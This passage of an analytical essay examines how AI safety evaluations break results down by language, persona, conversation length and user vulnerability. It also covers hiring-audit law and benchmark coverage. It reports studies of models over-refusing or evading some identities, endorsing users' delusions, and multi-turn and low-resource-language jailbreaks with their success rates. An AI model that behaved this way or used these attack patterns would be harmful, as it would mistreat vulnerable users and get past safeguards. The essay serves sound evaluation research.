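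Reporting the spread between users would help, but the pharmacy needs to report harmful answers and over-refusals separately for each persona. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) measures how far the score for each identity is from the average over all identities. Here, both refusal rates are ten points from the average. But the chatbot makes 20 errors in 200 requests for each persona, so the same measure would show no spread if the pharmacy applied it to errors of any kind.

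A better average can also hide a worse result in one area. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) tested ten models with teenage and adult personas. On average, the models were more helpful and better at avoiding harm with teenagers than with adults. On emotional dependence, however, they showed the desired behaviour in 58.9% of cases with teenagers and 66.7% with adults.

### When different treatment is appropriate

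Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions should not depend on who the user is. That makes sense for a request that would be dangerous from anyone, but a nine-year-old and an adult may need different answers to the same question, and a model that ignored signs of the user's age would then be less safe. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026) scored models' answers to questions that children aged 7 to 11 might ask. Scores were 8.6% to 46.8% higher when the wording suggested a child than when it gave no clue, and a further 9.9% to 30.4% higher when the prompt stated the age.

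Equal refusal rates are the wrong target for some requests. An evaluator can instead decide what a good answer would be for each kind of user and count how often the model departs from it. This is harder when users claim to be nurses or security testers, because the model usually can't verify the claim.

Even where different treatment is justified, models don't apply it consistently. When *LUCid* (2026) told models the user was a teenager, they handled requests for explicit content almost perfectly but did very badly at recommending suitable films and television programmes. Google's Gemini refused some requests about alcohol and complied with others, although it had the user's age each time. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* (2026) found that models made more unsuitable recommendations to teenagers when the request lacked a warning word such as "explicit". Both results suggest the models were reacting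 to particular words more than to the user's age.

### Do the biographies resemble real users?

Li and colleagues acknowledge that few people introduce themselves with a paragraph about their ethnicity before asking a question. They also note that the biographies GPT-3.5 wrote reflect its own stereotypes. For example, the women's biographies mentioned their gender, but the men's did not. The differences in refusals show how the model treats its own idea of each group, which may not match how it treats actual members of that group.

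Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared stated identity with dialect. They asked Gemma 3 12B to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia on race, gender, politics and religion. Some prompts stated that the user was Black, white or Singaporean. Others had no biography, but gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English. The model refused outright only 38 times in all six conditions together. Far more often it gave an evasive answer, such as asking for the full prompt, which would count as a deflection:

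| Prompt | Evasive answers |
|---|---|
| Biography, Black user | 630 |
| Biography, white or Singaporean user (average) | 424 |
| No biography, African American English | 116 |
| No biography, standard English | 95 |
| No biography, Singaporean English | 16 |

These counts suggest that most of the drop in evasive answers came from removing the biography. Without one, evasive answers were already rare in standard English and slightly more common in African American English, and only Singaporean English reduced them further. Haq and Saldías instead conclude that dialect works like a jailbreak. Stating that the user was Black also had a separate effect, raising the estimated chance of a refusal or evasion by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that the user was white. The second model, Qwen 3 VL 8B, never refused or evaded.

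Tests with biographies may therefore exaggerate how often a model refuses people who never describe themselves. They are more realistic for chatbots with memory, which may add stored facts about the user to each new conversation. *Beyond Prompt Heuristics* imitates such a system by adding the line "user is a teen" to each request. Li and colleagues suggest that researchers with access to records of real conversations could measure how much these differences affect users.

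## Failures that appear only when conditions combine

Most of the tests described so far changed one thing at a time, such as the language of a request or the user's biography. Real conversations can combine several conditions, as when someone writes in Zulu, two hours into a chat, after mentioning an illness. Two conditions interact when the failure rate with both present differs from the rate expected from their separate effects.

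Suppose the pharmacy sends its chatbot the same 100 harmful requests in four settings and counts the harmful answers:

| | First message | Late in a long conversation |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2 of 100 | 6 of 100 |
| Welsh | 4 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

On its own, Welsh adds 2 harmful answers and a long conversation adds 4. If these effects simply added up, long conversations in Welsh would produce 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 harmful answers. They produce 40, so the interaction is 32 in 100. With f for the failure rate, the formula is

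interaction = f(both) − f(first only) − f(second only) + f(neither)

which here gives 40 − 4 − 6 + 2 = 32.

If long conversations in English had produced 38 harmful answers instead of 6, the prediction for long conversations in Welsh would be 4 + 38 − 2 = 40. That matches the measured number, so the interaction would be zero. Welsh speakers would be just as badly off, but the cause would be one strong factor, conversation length. A tester could find that problem by trying long conversations only in English, but could find the interaction in the table only by testing both conditions together.

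Gender Shades found a large interaction between skin tone and gender in Face++, a commercial product. The product's error rates were 0.8% on lighter men, 0.7% on darker men and 6.0% on lighter women. If the two effects added, the error rate on darker women would be 0.7 + 6.0 − 0.8 = 5.9%, but the measured rate was 34.5%.

Whether two conditions interact can depend on whether their effects are added or multiplied. In the pharmacy's table, Welsh doubles the failure rate and a long conversation triples it, so adding the effects predicts 8 harmful answers and multiplying them predicts 12. A result of 12 would be an interaction only if the effects are added, but 40 is far above both predictions. Adding can also predict impossible rates. If each of two conditions raises the failure rate from 2% to 60%, the prediction is 118%, and the measured interaction has to be negative because the real rate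 can't exceed 100%.

### Long conversations in four African languages

Marx and Dunaiski tested both translation and multi-turn conversations, in which the user sends several messages. They used seven commercial models in English, Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu.

Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers to more than 10% of single translated requests in any language. Its rate was 17.4% in isiZulu, or about eight of 47 requests, and 13.0% in Kiswahili. Language affected how often the models gave irrelevant or nonsensical answers, but its effect on the rate of harmful answers was not statistically significant.

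Multi-turn conversations succeeded far more often. Attack success rates ranged from 52.7% to 83.6% across the models in English, from 60.0% to 78.2% in Afrikaans and from 41.8% to 70.9% in Kiswahili. Those conversations followed a fixed script, which software had translated. Marx and Dunaiski then asked native speakers to correct the opening message and continue the conversation themselves:

| Average attack success rate | Scripted | Native speakers | Change in points |
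|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |
| All five | 59.8% | 75.8% | +16.0 |

Conversation appears to be one strong factor, since the rates are high even in English. The effect of language also seems to reverse, as English had the lowest rate for every model with single requests but the highest average in scripted conversations.

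That reversal can't be treated as an interaction because the two tests used different requests. The 47 single requests came from MultiJail, and the 55 conversations came from a collection of 537 that had already worked in English. Translating a conversation that already works is more likely to weaken it than improve it, so this selection favours high rates in English. The isiXhosa and isiZulu conversations also drew more deflections, which lowered their rates.

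Attacks in low-resource languages succeeded more often when native speakers took over, and much of the increase probably came from having a person who could adapt to the model's replies. Marx and Dunaiski conclude instead that translation quality decides whether these attacks succeed. But the success rate in English, where there was no translation to correct, rose by 15.3 points, more than in Kiswahili, isiZulu or isiXhosa. Only Afrikaans had a larger increase, 4.7 points above that of English.

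The choice of models may also have contributed. The scripted averages match a mean over all seven models, but the native speakers tested only three. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had the lowest scripted rates in English, Afrikaans and Kiswahili, was not among them. Results also varied greatly between speakers, from 29% to 79% for the three isiZulu speakers, and the Kiswahili figure comes from one speaker and ten conversations. All seven models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

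*MultiBreak* (2026) compares single requests and conversations more fairly by using the same harmful aims for both. Conversations still succeeded more often, and more turns raised the rate further. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) tested newer models in Chinese and English. Most gave unsafe answers slightly more often in Chinese, and the rate rose steadily with each turn. But these are separate averages for language and length, so they can't show whether long conversations raise the rate more in Chinese than in English. That would require testing the same requests in short and long conversations in both languages.

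### Length and persistence

Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, followed the same two harmful requests through much longer conversations. One concerned specialised medical advice and the other weapons. They tested three open models, and a second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request. The classifier Llama Guard judged every answer. These are the shares of answers it judged safe:

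| Model and request | 1st answer | 6th answer | 51st answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A test that stopped at the first answer would have rated all three models perfectly safe on the weapons request. Most of the decline came within six answers, so a fairly short conversation would have revealed it.

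The models' answers kept getting worse later in the conversations, even though more of the simulated user's messages counted as safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They also warn that a message can look safe while still pursuing a harmful aim.

The study shows that long, persistent pressure has a strong effect, but it can't show whether length alone does, because every simulated user was persistent. To separate length from persistence, researchers would also need long conversations in which an ordinary user makes the harmful request only at the end. The exact rates depend on a single classifier and two requests.

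### Users in distress

Some long conversations involve people in crisis rather than attackers. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer its safeguards should prevent.

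Two months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common such conversations are. In a given week, about 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts this into people, using a figure of roughly 800 million weekly users:

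800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000

Another 0.07%, or about 560,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap, and OpenAI cautions that the estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

Failures in conversations about suicide would barely change ChatGPT's average score over all messages. About 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so if ChatGPT mishandled every one of them and nothing else, it would still score 99.95%.

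OpenAI therefore also tests its models on difficult cases. On more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm, a new version of GPT-5 behaved as intended 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these cases because models tend to fail on them, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give a valid estimate of how many people get a bad answer. On a separate set of long conversations, OpenAI reports over 95% reliability for its latest models.

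OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described how a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different after earlier signs of distress, which is in effect an interaction. For example, a question about a medicine may be routine from most people but worrying from someone who has just talked about wanting to die. A model could get excellent results on a test of distressed messages and a separate test of medicine questions without being tested on the combination.

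The warning signs can also be in an earlier chat, so OpenAI now has a model write short, temporary notes about serious risks for ChatGPT to use in later chats. OpenAI reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% improvement could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

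### Distress combined with delusion

In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) directly tested how distress and delusion interact. They created 30 fictional users based on reports of chatbots reinforcing people's delusions. A language model played each user in matched 16-turn conversations. The user's distress rose in the same way in both versions, ending with four turns about self-harm or harming others, but in one version the user also held a delusional belief, such as having a divine mission.

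The six tested models detected distress about equally often whether or not the user was delusional, but they directed delusional users to professional or other support up to 4.5 times less often. This is an interaction because distress normally prompts a model to suggest help, and delusion weakens that response.

With delusional users, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 each endorsed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns, compared with 41% for Llama 3.3 70B and 53% to 61% for three smaller models. All six stayed below 6% with users who were only distressed. This difference between delusional and distressed users is weaker evidence of an interaction than the drop in suggestions to seek help, because a model can hardly endorse a delusion that the user never expressed, while both versions of the user needed help.

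When Aquilina and colleagues had models assess the user's distress before replying, safety improved in conversations only about distress, but not in delusional ones. A developer who tested this fix only on ordinary distress would have thought it worked. Having the models check for delusion and plan a suitable response helped with delusional users, but did not fully restore the rate at which the models suggested help.

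### The same advice for different users

A model that gives everyone the same answer can still put some people at risk. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected answers from three models to ordinary questions about health and money. An LLM judge, OpenAI's o3, rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first without and then with a profile of the user. The profiles, written by people who reported professional experience in healthcare or finance, described users with low, medium or high vulnerability.

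| Average safety rating | No profile | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, finance | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| GPT-5, health | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, finance | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, health | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, finance | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, health | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

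The judge rated the answers as safe (about 5 on the scale) when it had no user profile, but rated the same answers as somewhat unsafe (about 3) for highly vulnerable users.

One question was how to lose weight without a gym or an expensive diet plan. The answer recommended eating a little less, walking more and checking one's weight once or twice a week. This is ordinary advice for most adults, but the profile described a 17-year-old who had recently regained weight after anorexia, for whom counting calories and checking her weight could trigger a relapse. The answer included advice to consult a professional for people with a history of disordered eating, but only at the end. This is an interaction because the danger comes from the combination of the advice and the reader.

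The averages look more like the effect of one strong factor than of a combination. High vulnerability lowered the rating by 1.8 to 2.2 points for every model and both subjects. The table would look much the same if the judge tended to mark down any advice to someone with many problems, and Kempermann and colleagues did not have experts check the ratings. To test for this tendency, one could rate the weight-loss advice for a healthy adult with heavy debts. If the rating still fell by two points, the drop would probably reflect the profile more than the danger of the advice.

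The other published example raises the same doubt. A delivery driver with $3,500 of credit card debt asks what to do with a small inheritance. Kempermann and colleagues consider the answer harmful partly because it suggests putting the money in savings while the driver decides, although savings earn less than the debt costs. But the answer also recommends paying off credit cards.

The researchers then added up to five facts about the user to the question, so that the model could adjust its advice. The ratings for highly vulnerable users rose from about 3 to almost 4, still roughly a point below the ratings given without the user's profile. Testing with more detailed questions would therefore not be enough, because the judge also needs information about the user who will read the answer.

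### Requests in mixed languages

Tests of language usually translate the whole request. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* instead separately translated the instruction, such as a request for a set of steps, and the harmful content it concerns. Each part could be in English, Chinese or Spanish, while the rest stayed in English.

These are the refusal rates for Spanish, according to one of the study's two LLM judges. The last column adds up the separate effects to predict the rate when both parts are in Spanish.

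| Model | All English | Instruction in Spanish | Harmful content in Spanish | Both in Spanish | Predicted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.3% | 95.3% | 89.4% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek | 97.4% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 88.9% | 88.4% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 75.8% |

Mistral's refusal rate fell by almost 13 points when only the harmful content was in Spanish, but by half a point when only the instruction was. Translating both made little further difference. The drop came mainly from the language of the harmful content, not from an interaction between the two. A test that translated both together would have found nearly all of the drop.

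DeepSeek is a partial exception. When both parts were in Spanish, it refused 3.2 points more often than predicted according to one judge and 4.7 points more often according to the other. Of eight tests for interactions in Gemini and DeepSeek, only this one remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. But the interaction made the combination safer than predicted, so it is not a hidden failure.

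The drop in refusals led to more harmful answers. Mistral gave harmful answers to 11.1% of the all-English requests and 22.6% of those with the harmful content in Spanish. The increase may come from the amount of translated text rather than its role in the request, because the harmful content is usually longer than the instruction. In Chinese, it averaged 14.3 characters, compared with 5.3 for the instruction. The study covers only languages with plenty of training text, so it can't show what would happen in languages with little, such as Zulu.

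### Web pages in another language

*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, also from October 2026, separately varied the language of the request, of a web page the model could fetch, and of the answer. The models' tendency to fetch more pages for harmful requests in other languages might extend to requests of any kind, so the researchers also tried harmless ones. These are approximate rates for four commercial models:

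| Share of requests for which the model fetched the page | English | Igbo |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 96% | 95% |
| Harmful requests | 39% | 73% |

The effect of language depended on whether the request was harmful. Switching to Igbo raised the fetch rate by 34 points for harmful requests and hardly changed it for harmless ones. Part of this contrast is unavoidable, because the harmless rate was already about 96% and could not have risen by more than about 4 points. Odds, the ratio of fetched to unfetched requests, do not have this limit. The odds for harmful requests rose about fourfold. The same increase would have taken the harmless rate to about 99%, but it stayed near 95%. The models therefore seem to have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

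Translating only the page did not consistently increase harmful answers. The rate fell by an average of 0.9 points in four small open models and 3.1 points in the four commercial ones. But most answers were still in English, so the researchers then required the models to answer in the page's language. Among requests for which the commercial models fetched the page under both instructions, harmful answers rose from 50.3% with English answers to 57.4% with answers in the page's language. The increase was 12.3 points for Chinese and Hindi but 1.4 for Igbo and Swahili. GPT-4.1 gave far fewer harmful answers in Swahili, which offset increases in the other three models.

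The effect of the request's language also depended on the model. The table shows how often a harmful request led to a harmful answer once the model had fetched the page:

| Models | English requests | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole requests |
|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Two mid-sized open models | 56.0% | 62.8% |
| Four commercial models | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| All ten | 55.5% | 57.9% |

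The average for all ten models rose by only 2.4 points because a 12-point fall in the small models offset most of a 14-point increase in the commercial ones. The fall doesn't mean the small models became safer. In a separate check, they could state the aim of a harmful request 99.2% of the time in English, but only 10.0% to 48.4% in these four languages. Their estimated refusal rate stayed near 25%, while the share of their answers that failed to address the task rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

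## Who decides which groups and conditions are tested

Nobody can test every combination of language, persona and conversation length. Ten languages, ten personas and five lengths make 500 combinations, and testing each one 100 times would take 50,000 conversations. Someone therefore has to choose which combinations to test. New York City sets the groups by law for hiring tools, but chatbot companies and the researchers who write benchmarks mostly make that choice themselves.

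### The choices behind a test

Barocas and colleagues describe the choices in any disaggregated evaluation, using face analysis as their main example. An evaluator first needs a goal, such as showing that a gap exists or finding its cause. A confirmatory test starts from a stated hypothesis and has to account for everything else that could affect the result, while an exploratory test only looks for signs of a problem. Barocas and colleagues consider most of the well-known tests exploratory. Gender Shades, for example, used portraits with similar lighting and poses but did not account for hairstyle, so researchers could still argue years later whether hair caused the errors.

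Who runs the test also matters. Outsiders have more credibility when the results embarrass a company, but they usually see only a system's outputs, and some systems have no public outputs. Developers know their systems better and can test them before release, but in 2021, when Barocas and colleagues were writing, they seldom published what they found.

Another choice is which part of the system to test. Face recognition software can't identify a face until other software has detected it, so a test that uses only detected faces leaves out every face the software failed to detect. A test of the pharmacy's phone line could have the same problem. Suppose that 100 people with strong accents call, and the line fails to transcribe 30 calls and handles 63 of the other 70 correctly. A test that scores only transcribed calls gives 90%, but only 63% of the callers got what they needed. Testing software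 alone also leaves out the people who act on its results. The British police say that trained staff check every possible match, but a test of the search tool doesn't measure how many wrong matches they catch.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish grouping people by social categories, such as race, from grouping them by properties that an observer can see, such as skin tone. Race matters more for detecting injustice, but someone has to decide each person's race. Asking people is best but often impossible, and guessing from photographs can be wrong or offensive. Grouping by skin tone avoids some of these problems but makes it hard to draw conclusions about race.

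Some people may not want to be included in a subgroup test, because a record of who belongs to which group can do harm. For example, a pharmacy that wanted to publish its phone line's score for callers who stammer would need a list of those callers, and some of them might prefer a worse phone line to being listed.

The evaluator then has to account for other differences between the groups. In NIST's 2019 study, algorithms failed to match two photographs of the same person more often for Asian people than for Black or white people, but the time between the photographs also differed between the groups and may have caused the gap. An evaluator can rule out a factor by holding it constant, for instance by using only photographs without glasses. But if glasses cause more errors for women than for men, the evaluator will then miss that difference. Including people with and without glasses in every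 group is more informative but requires much more data.

An existing collection is the cheapest source of test data, but it may include few people from small groups. Collecting pictures from websites gives the evaluator more control over who is included, but the people pictured have rarely agreed to this use, since the photographer usually chooses the licence. Records from a system already in use reflect its real users, but may not show which group each person belongs to.

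### A law that fixes the groups

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), it was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers software that employers use to decide whom to hire or promote, for example by scoring CVs. Employers must have an independent auditor audit the tool every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool.

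The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out which groups an audit must cover. The auditor has to report results by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The categories come from a federal form for reporting on a workforce, and in the department's examples there are two sexes and seven racial or ethnic groups, or 14 combinations. For each one, the auditor calculates

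impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

The department illustrates this with an invented tool that selects people for interviews from 2,571 applicants. These are six of the 14 combined groups:

| Group | Applicants | Share of applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 16.0% | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
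| Hispanic or Latino women | 190 | 7.4% | 82 | 43.2% | 0.827 |
| Black men | 226 | 8.8% | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women | 32 | 1.2% | 15 | 46.9% | 0.898 |
| Native American or Alaska Native men | 24 | 0.9% | 11 | 45.8% | 0.878 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 0.7% | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

White men have the highest selection rate, so the rule divides every other group's rate by theirs. For Black men, the ratio is 42.0 / 52.2, or about 0.81. The rule sets no minimum ratio, but its formula follows federal guidelines that generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

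Analyzing sex and race together can show a much larger disparity than analyzing each separately. In the department's second example, a tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The impact ratio is 0.82 for women and 0.65 for Asian people, but only 0.33 for Asian women.

### What the 2% clause can hide

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The department added this clause to the final version after consulting employers, software makers, law firms and campaigners. The clause applies to the last three groups in the table above. Without them, the lowest ratio rises from 0.789 to 0.806, so no group is below 0.8.

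In this case the clause hides very little. The ratio of 0.789 is based on 17 women, and it would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more. The auditor must also explain the omission and publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could still work out the ratio.

The clause is harder to defend in a large audit, because it depends on a group's share of the data, not its size. Among a million applicants, an auditor could leave out the ratio for a group of 19,000. If the tool selected 10% of that group and 50% of the most selected group, the ratio would be 0.2, which is too low to be due to chance. Yet in the "culture fit" example, the auditor has to include a group of four men, because four is 2.4% of 168. The clause would make more sense if it set a minimum number of people instead of a minimum share.

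Leaving out people whose sex or race is unknown may create a bigger gap. The first example has 250 of them, over three times as many as the three smallest groups combined, and the auditor has to report only their number. If 50 of them were Black men and the tool rejected them all, the true selection rate for Black men would be 95 out of 276, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.81 to 0.66.

An audit can also hide differences between employers, because several of them may pool their data. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool selects 50 men and 50 women, while at the tenth it selects 50 men and 10 women. In the pooled data, it selects 500 of the 1,000 men and 460 of the 1,000 women, so the selection rate for women is 0.92 times the rate for men. At the tenth employer it is 0.2 times the rate for men, but the rule doesn't require separate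 results for each employer.

The department's example contains a mistake that shows up when its tables are compared. The table by race shows the tool selecting 204 of 408 Hispanic applicants, or 50%, for a ratio of 0.97. But the table by race and sex gives 43.9% for Hispanic men and 43.2% for Hispanic women, and the rate for a whole group can't be higher than the rates for both of its parts. Adding up the men and women gives 172 of 395, or 43.5%, for a ratio of 0.84. Applicants of unknown sex can't explain the difference, because the table by race has only 13 more applicants but 32 more people selected.

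### What the audits leave out

The required audits cover sex and race, but not age or disability. A tool needs an audit if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. A score that counts exactly as much as an interview therefore seems to be exempt.

The choice of metric limits the audits too. An impact ratio compares how often a tool selects people from each group, not how often it is right, so a tool that picked applicants by lottery would score very well. For tools that score applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, but an employer may interview only the top 5%. The ratio would be 1.00 if women and men were equally likely to score above the median, even if everyone in the top 5% were a man.

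### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller audited New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. City officials had checked 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. Several of these could be in one audit, but the difference is too large to be explained by a few borderline cases.

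The city relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department responsible. Fixing the call routing might not help much, because rejected applicants can see the decision about themselves but not the selection rate for a whole group. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that a structured review is often the only way to detect violations. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

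Other laws leave more of the choice to companies. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but it doesn't require an audit. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to tell people about such tools. Its courts may consider any bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim.

The European Union's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, including hiring tools, to document accuracy both overall and for the specific people or groups the system is meant for. Unlike New York's rules, the Act has no fixed list of groups. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, which for hiring tools would last until December 2027 at the latest.

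### Developers choose their own tests

Developers of leading language models usually publish their safety results in a system card, a long document released with the model. They choose the tests, run many of them and decide what counts as a good result. For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used its standard set of safety tests, which cover its own usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias and integrity. The results were mixed compared with the previous version's, which a single combined score could not have shown.

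Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A low rate of harmful answers from Fable in those areas therefore doesn't show that Mythos is equally safe. The card also reports higher scores on biological risk that were still too low to reach Anthropic's next threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, criticises how the company judges these results and wants it to explain what score would have been high enough.

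A safety report that lists the languages tested is more useful than one that doesn't, but readers still need separate results for each language. OpenAI disclosed only in a footnote to its GPT-4 system card that it had tested its safety measures mostly in English.

### Can a benchmark reveal a harm that its authors left out?

Madhava Gaikwad, an independent researcher in Bengaluru, argues in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* that a benchmark will rarely reveal a harm its writers didn't include. They decide which harms, attacks and situations to test, and they tend to think of those in their own language and legal system. Software can search their list faster than people can, but it won't detect what is missing. Gaikwad calls the difference between the people a test was written for and the people who use the system the "threat-model coverage gap".

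Tests in other fields have had similar gaps, even when they were sound for what they covered. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged security systems by their mathematics, but when Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud in 1993, he found that almost all of it came from faulty installation, poor procedures and human error. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept most women who could become pregnant out of early drug trials, so doctors had mostly male data on doses and side effects.

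Gaikwad's own experiment took about two hours on a laptop. It used 100 requests from HarmBench, but Gaikwad dropped the 25 about copyright because they measured ability more than safety. Llama 3.1 8B could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, which made it look safer there. These are the unsafe answers to the other 75 requests:

| Unsafe answers | 50 plain requests | 25 requests with background text |
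|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 |

Attempts in the other five languages produced 35 unsafe answers out of 375 (9.3%). Gaikwad calculates that chance would produce a gap this large only about once in 770 tests. But this calculation treats the 375 attempts as separate requests, when they are the same 75 requests in five languages. A request that gets an unsafe answer in Hindi may be more likely to get one in Bengali.

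Comparing English with one other language at a time avoids the problem. Tagalog had the fewest unsafe answers, with five, and the model handled all five of those requests safely in English. If language made no difference, each of them would have been just as likely to fail only in English, so the probability that all five failed only in Tagalog is

(1/2)^5 = 1/32, or about 3%

For Swahili and Bengali, with eight unsafe answers each, the probability is 1 in 256. So the difference between English and the other languages is probably real, although translation errors or mistakes by the software that judged the answers could explain part of it.

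The experiment is weaker evidence for the argument about missing harms. It found failures in languages that an English test leaves out, but no new kind of harm, because every harm it tested was already on HarmBench's English list. It also used translation software and an automatic judge, without involving anyone from the places where people speak those languages, so automation can evidently find some of these failures once a person decides to look for them.

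Gaikwad also cites an automated test, MM-ART, that found up to 195% more safety failures in other languages than in English. But that figure compares long conversations in those languages with single requests in English, so conversation length may explain much of the increase. UbuntuGuard is more relevant, because 155 experts from African countries wrote the queries behind it. According to Gaikwad, it shows that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages.

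Gaikwad names three findings that would count against the argument:

- An automated attacker that worked only from an English-centred list found harms specific to other cultures as often as evaluators from those cultures do.
- The harms that English benchmarks miss turned out to be spread at random across languages and countries.
- Incident reports had no bias towards English, and developers learned of harms in other languages just as quickly.

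The small experiment is a first test of the second possibility, and its results supported Gaikwad's position. Zhang and colleagues found that Grok was less safe in English than in Bengali or Swahili. Their results for Grok don't fit a simple rule that English is always safest, but they don't look random either.

### Can incident reports fill the gap?

A developer could reply that no test has to be complete, because users and journalists report failures after release, the developer fixes them, and the next benchmark includes them. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, and suggests it may be why the experiment's 9.3% is so far below the 79% that Yong and colleagues found for GPT-4 in 2023. But the comparison is very weak evidence for this, because the 79% combines attempts in four languages and comes from a different model and different requests.

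Gender Shades is better evidence that companies can fix a failure once they know about it, since Microsoft had corrected most of its errors on darker-skinned women by the 2018 re-test. But outsiders chose the group and measured the error, so the case supports Gaikwad's call for outside evaluators as much as it supports fixing problems after release.

Gaikwad mainly objects that many failures never get reported. Databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so they contain too few harms to people outside the English-speaking world. Faster fixes don't help with a problem that nobody has recorded. New York's misrouted calls show that reports can go missing even in English, in a city with a law on the subject.

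A published report may not be enough either. Pulse oximeters are clip-on devices that estimate blood oxygen, and their makers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. Researchers described errors in patients with darker skin in 2005. Fifteen years later, another study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients.

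Incident reports are useful for finding failures that are easy to see and that affect people who know where to complain. They are a poor substitute for testing when the failure is a difference in rates, which no single user can observe, or when the people affected speak a language the developer doesn't monitor. They also come only after someone has been exposed to the failure.

### Letting users choose

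Another option is to let the people who use the results decide. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose this for leaderboards, which rank language models by average score. They studied 135,634 votes on 53 models, cast from April to July 2025 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one.

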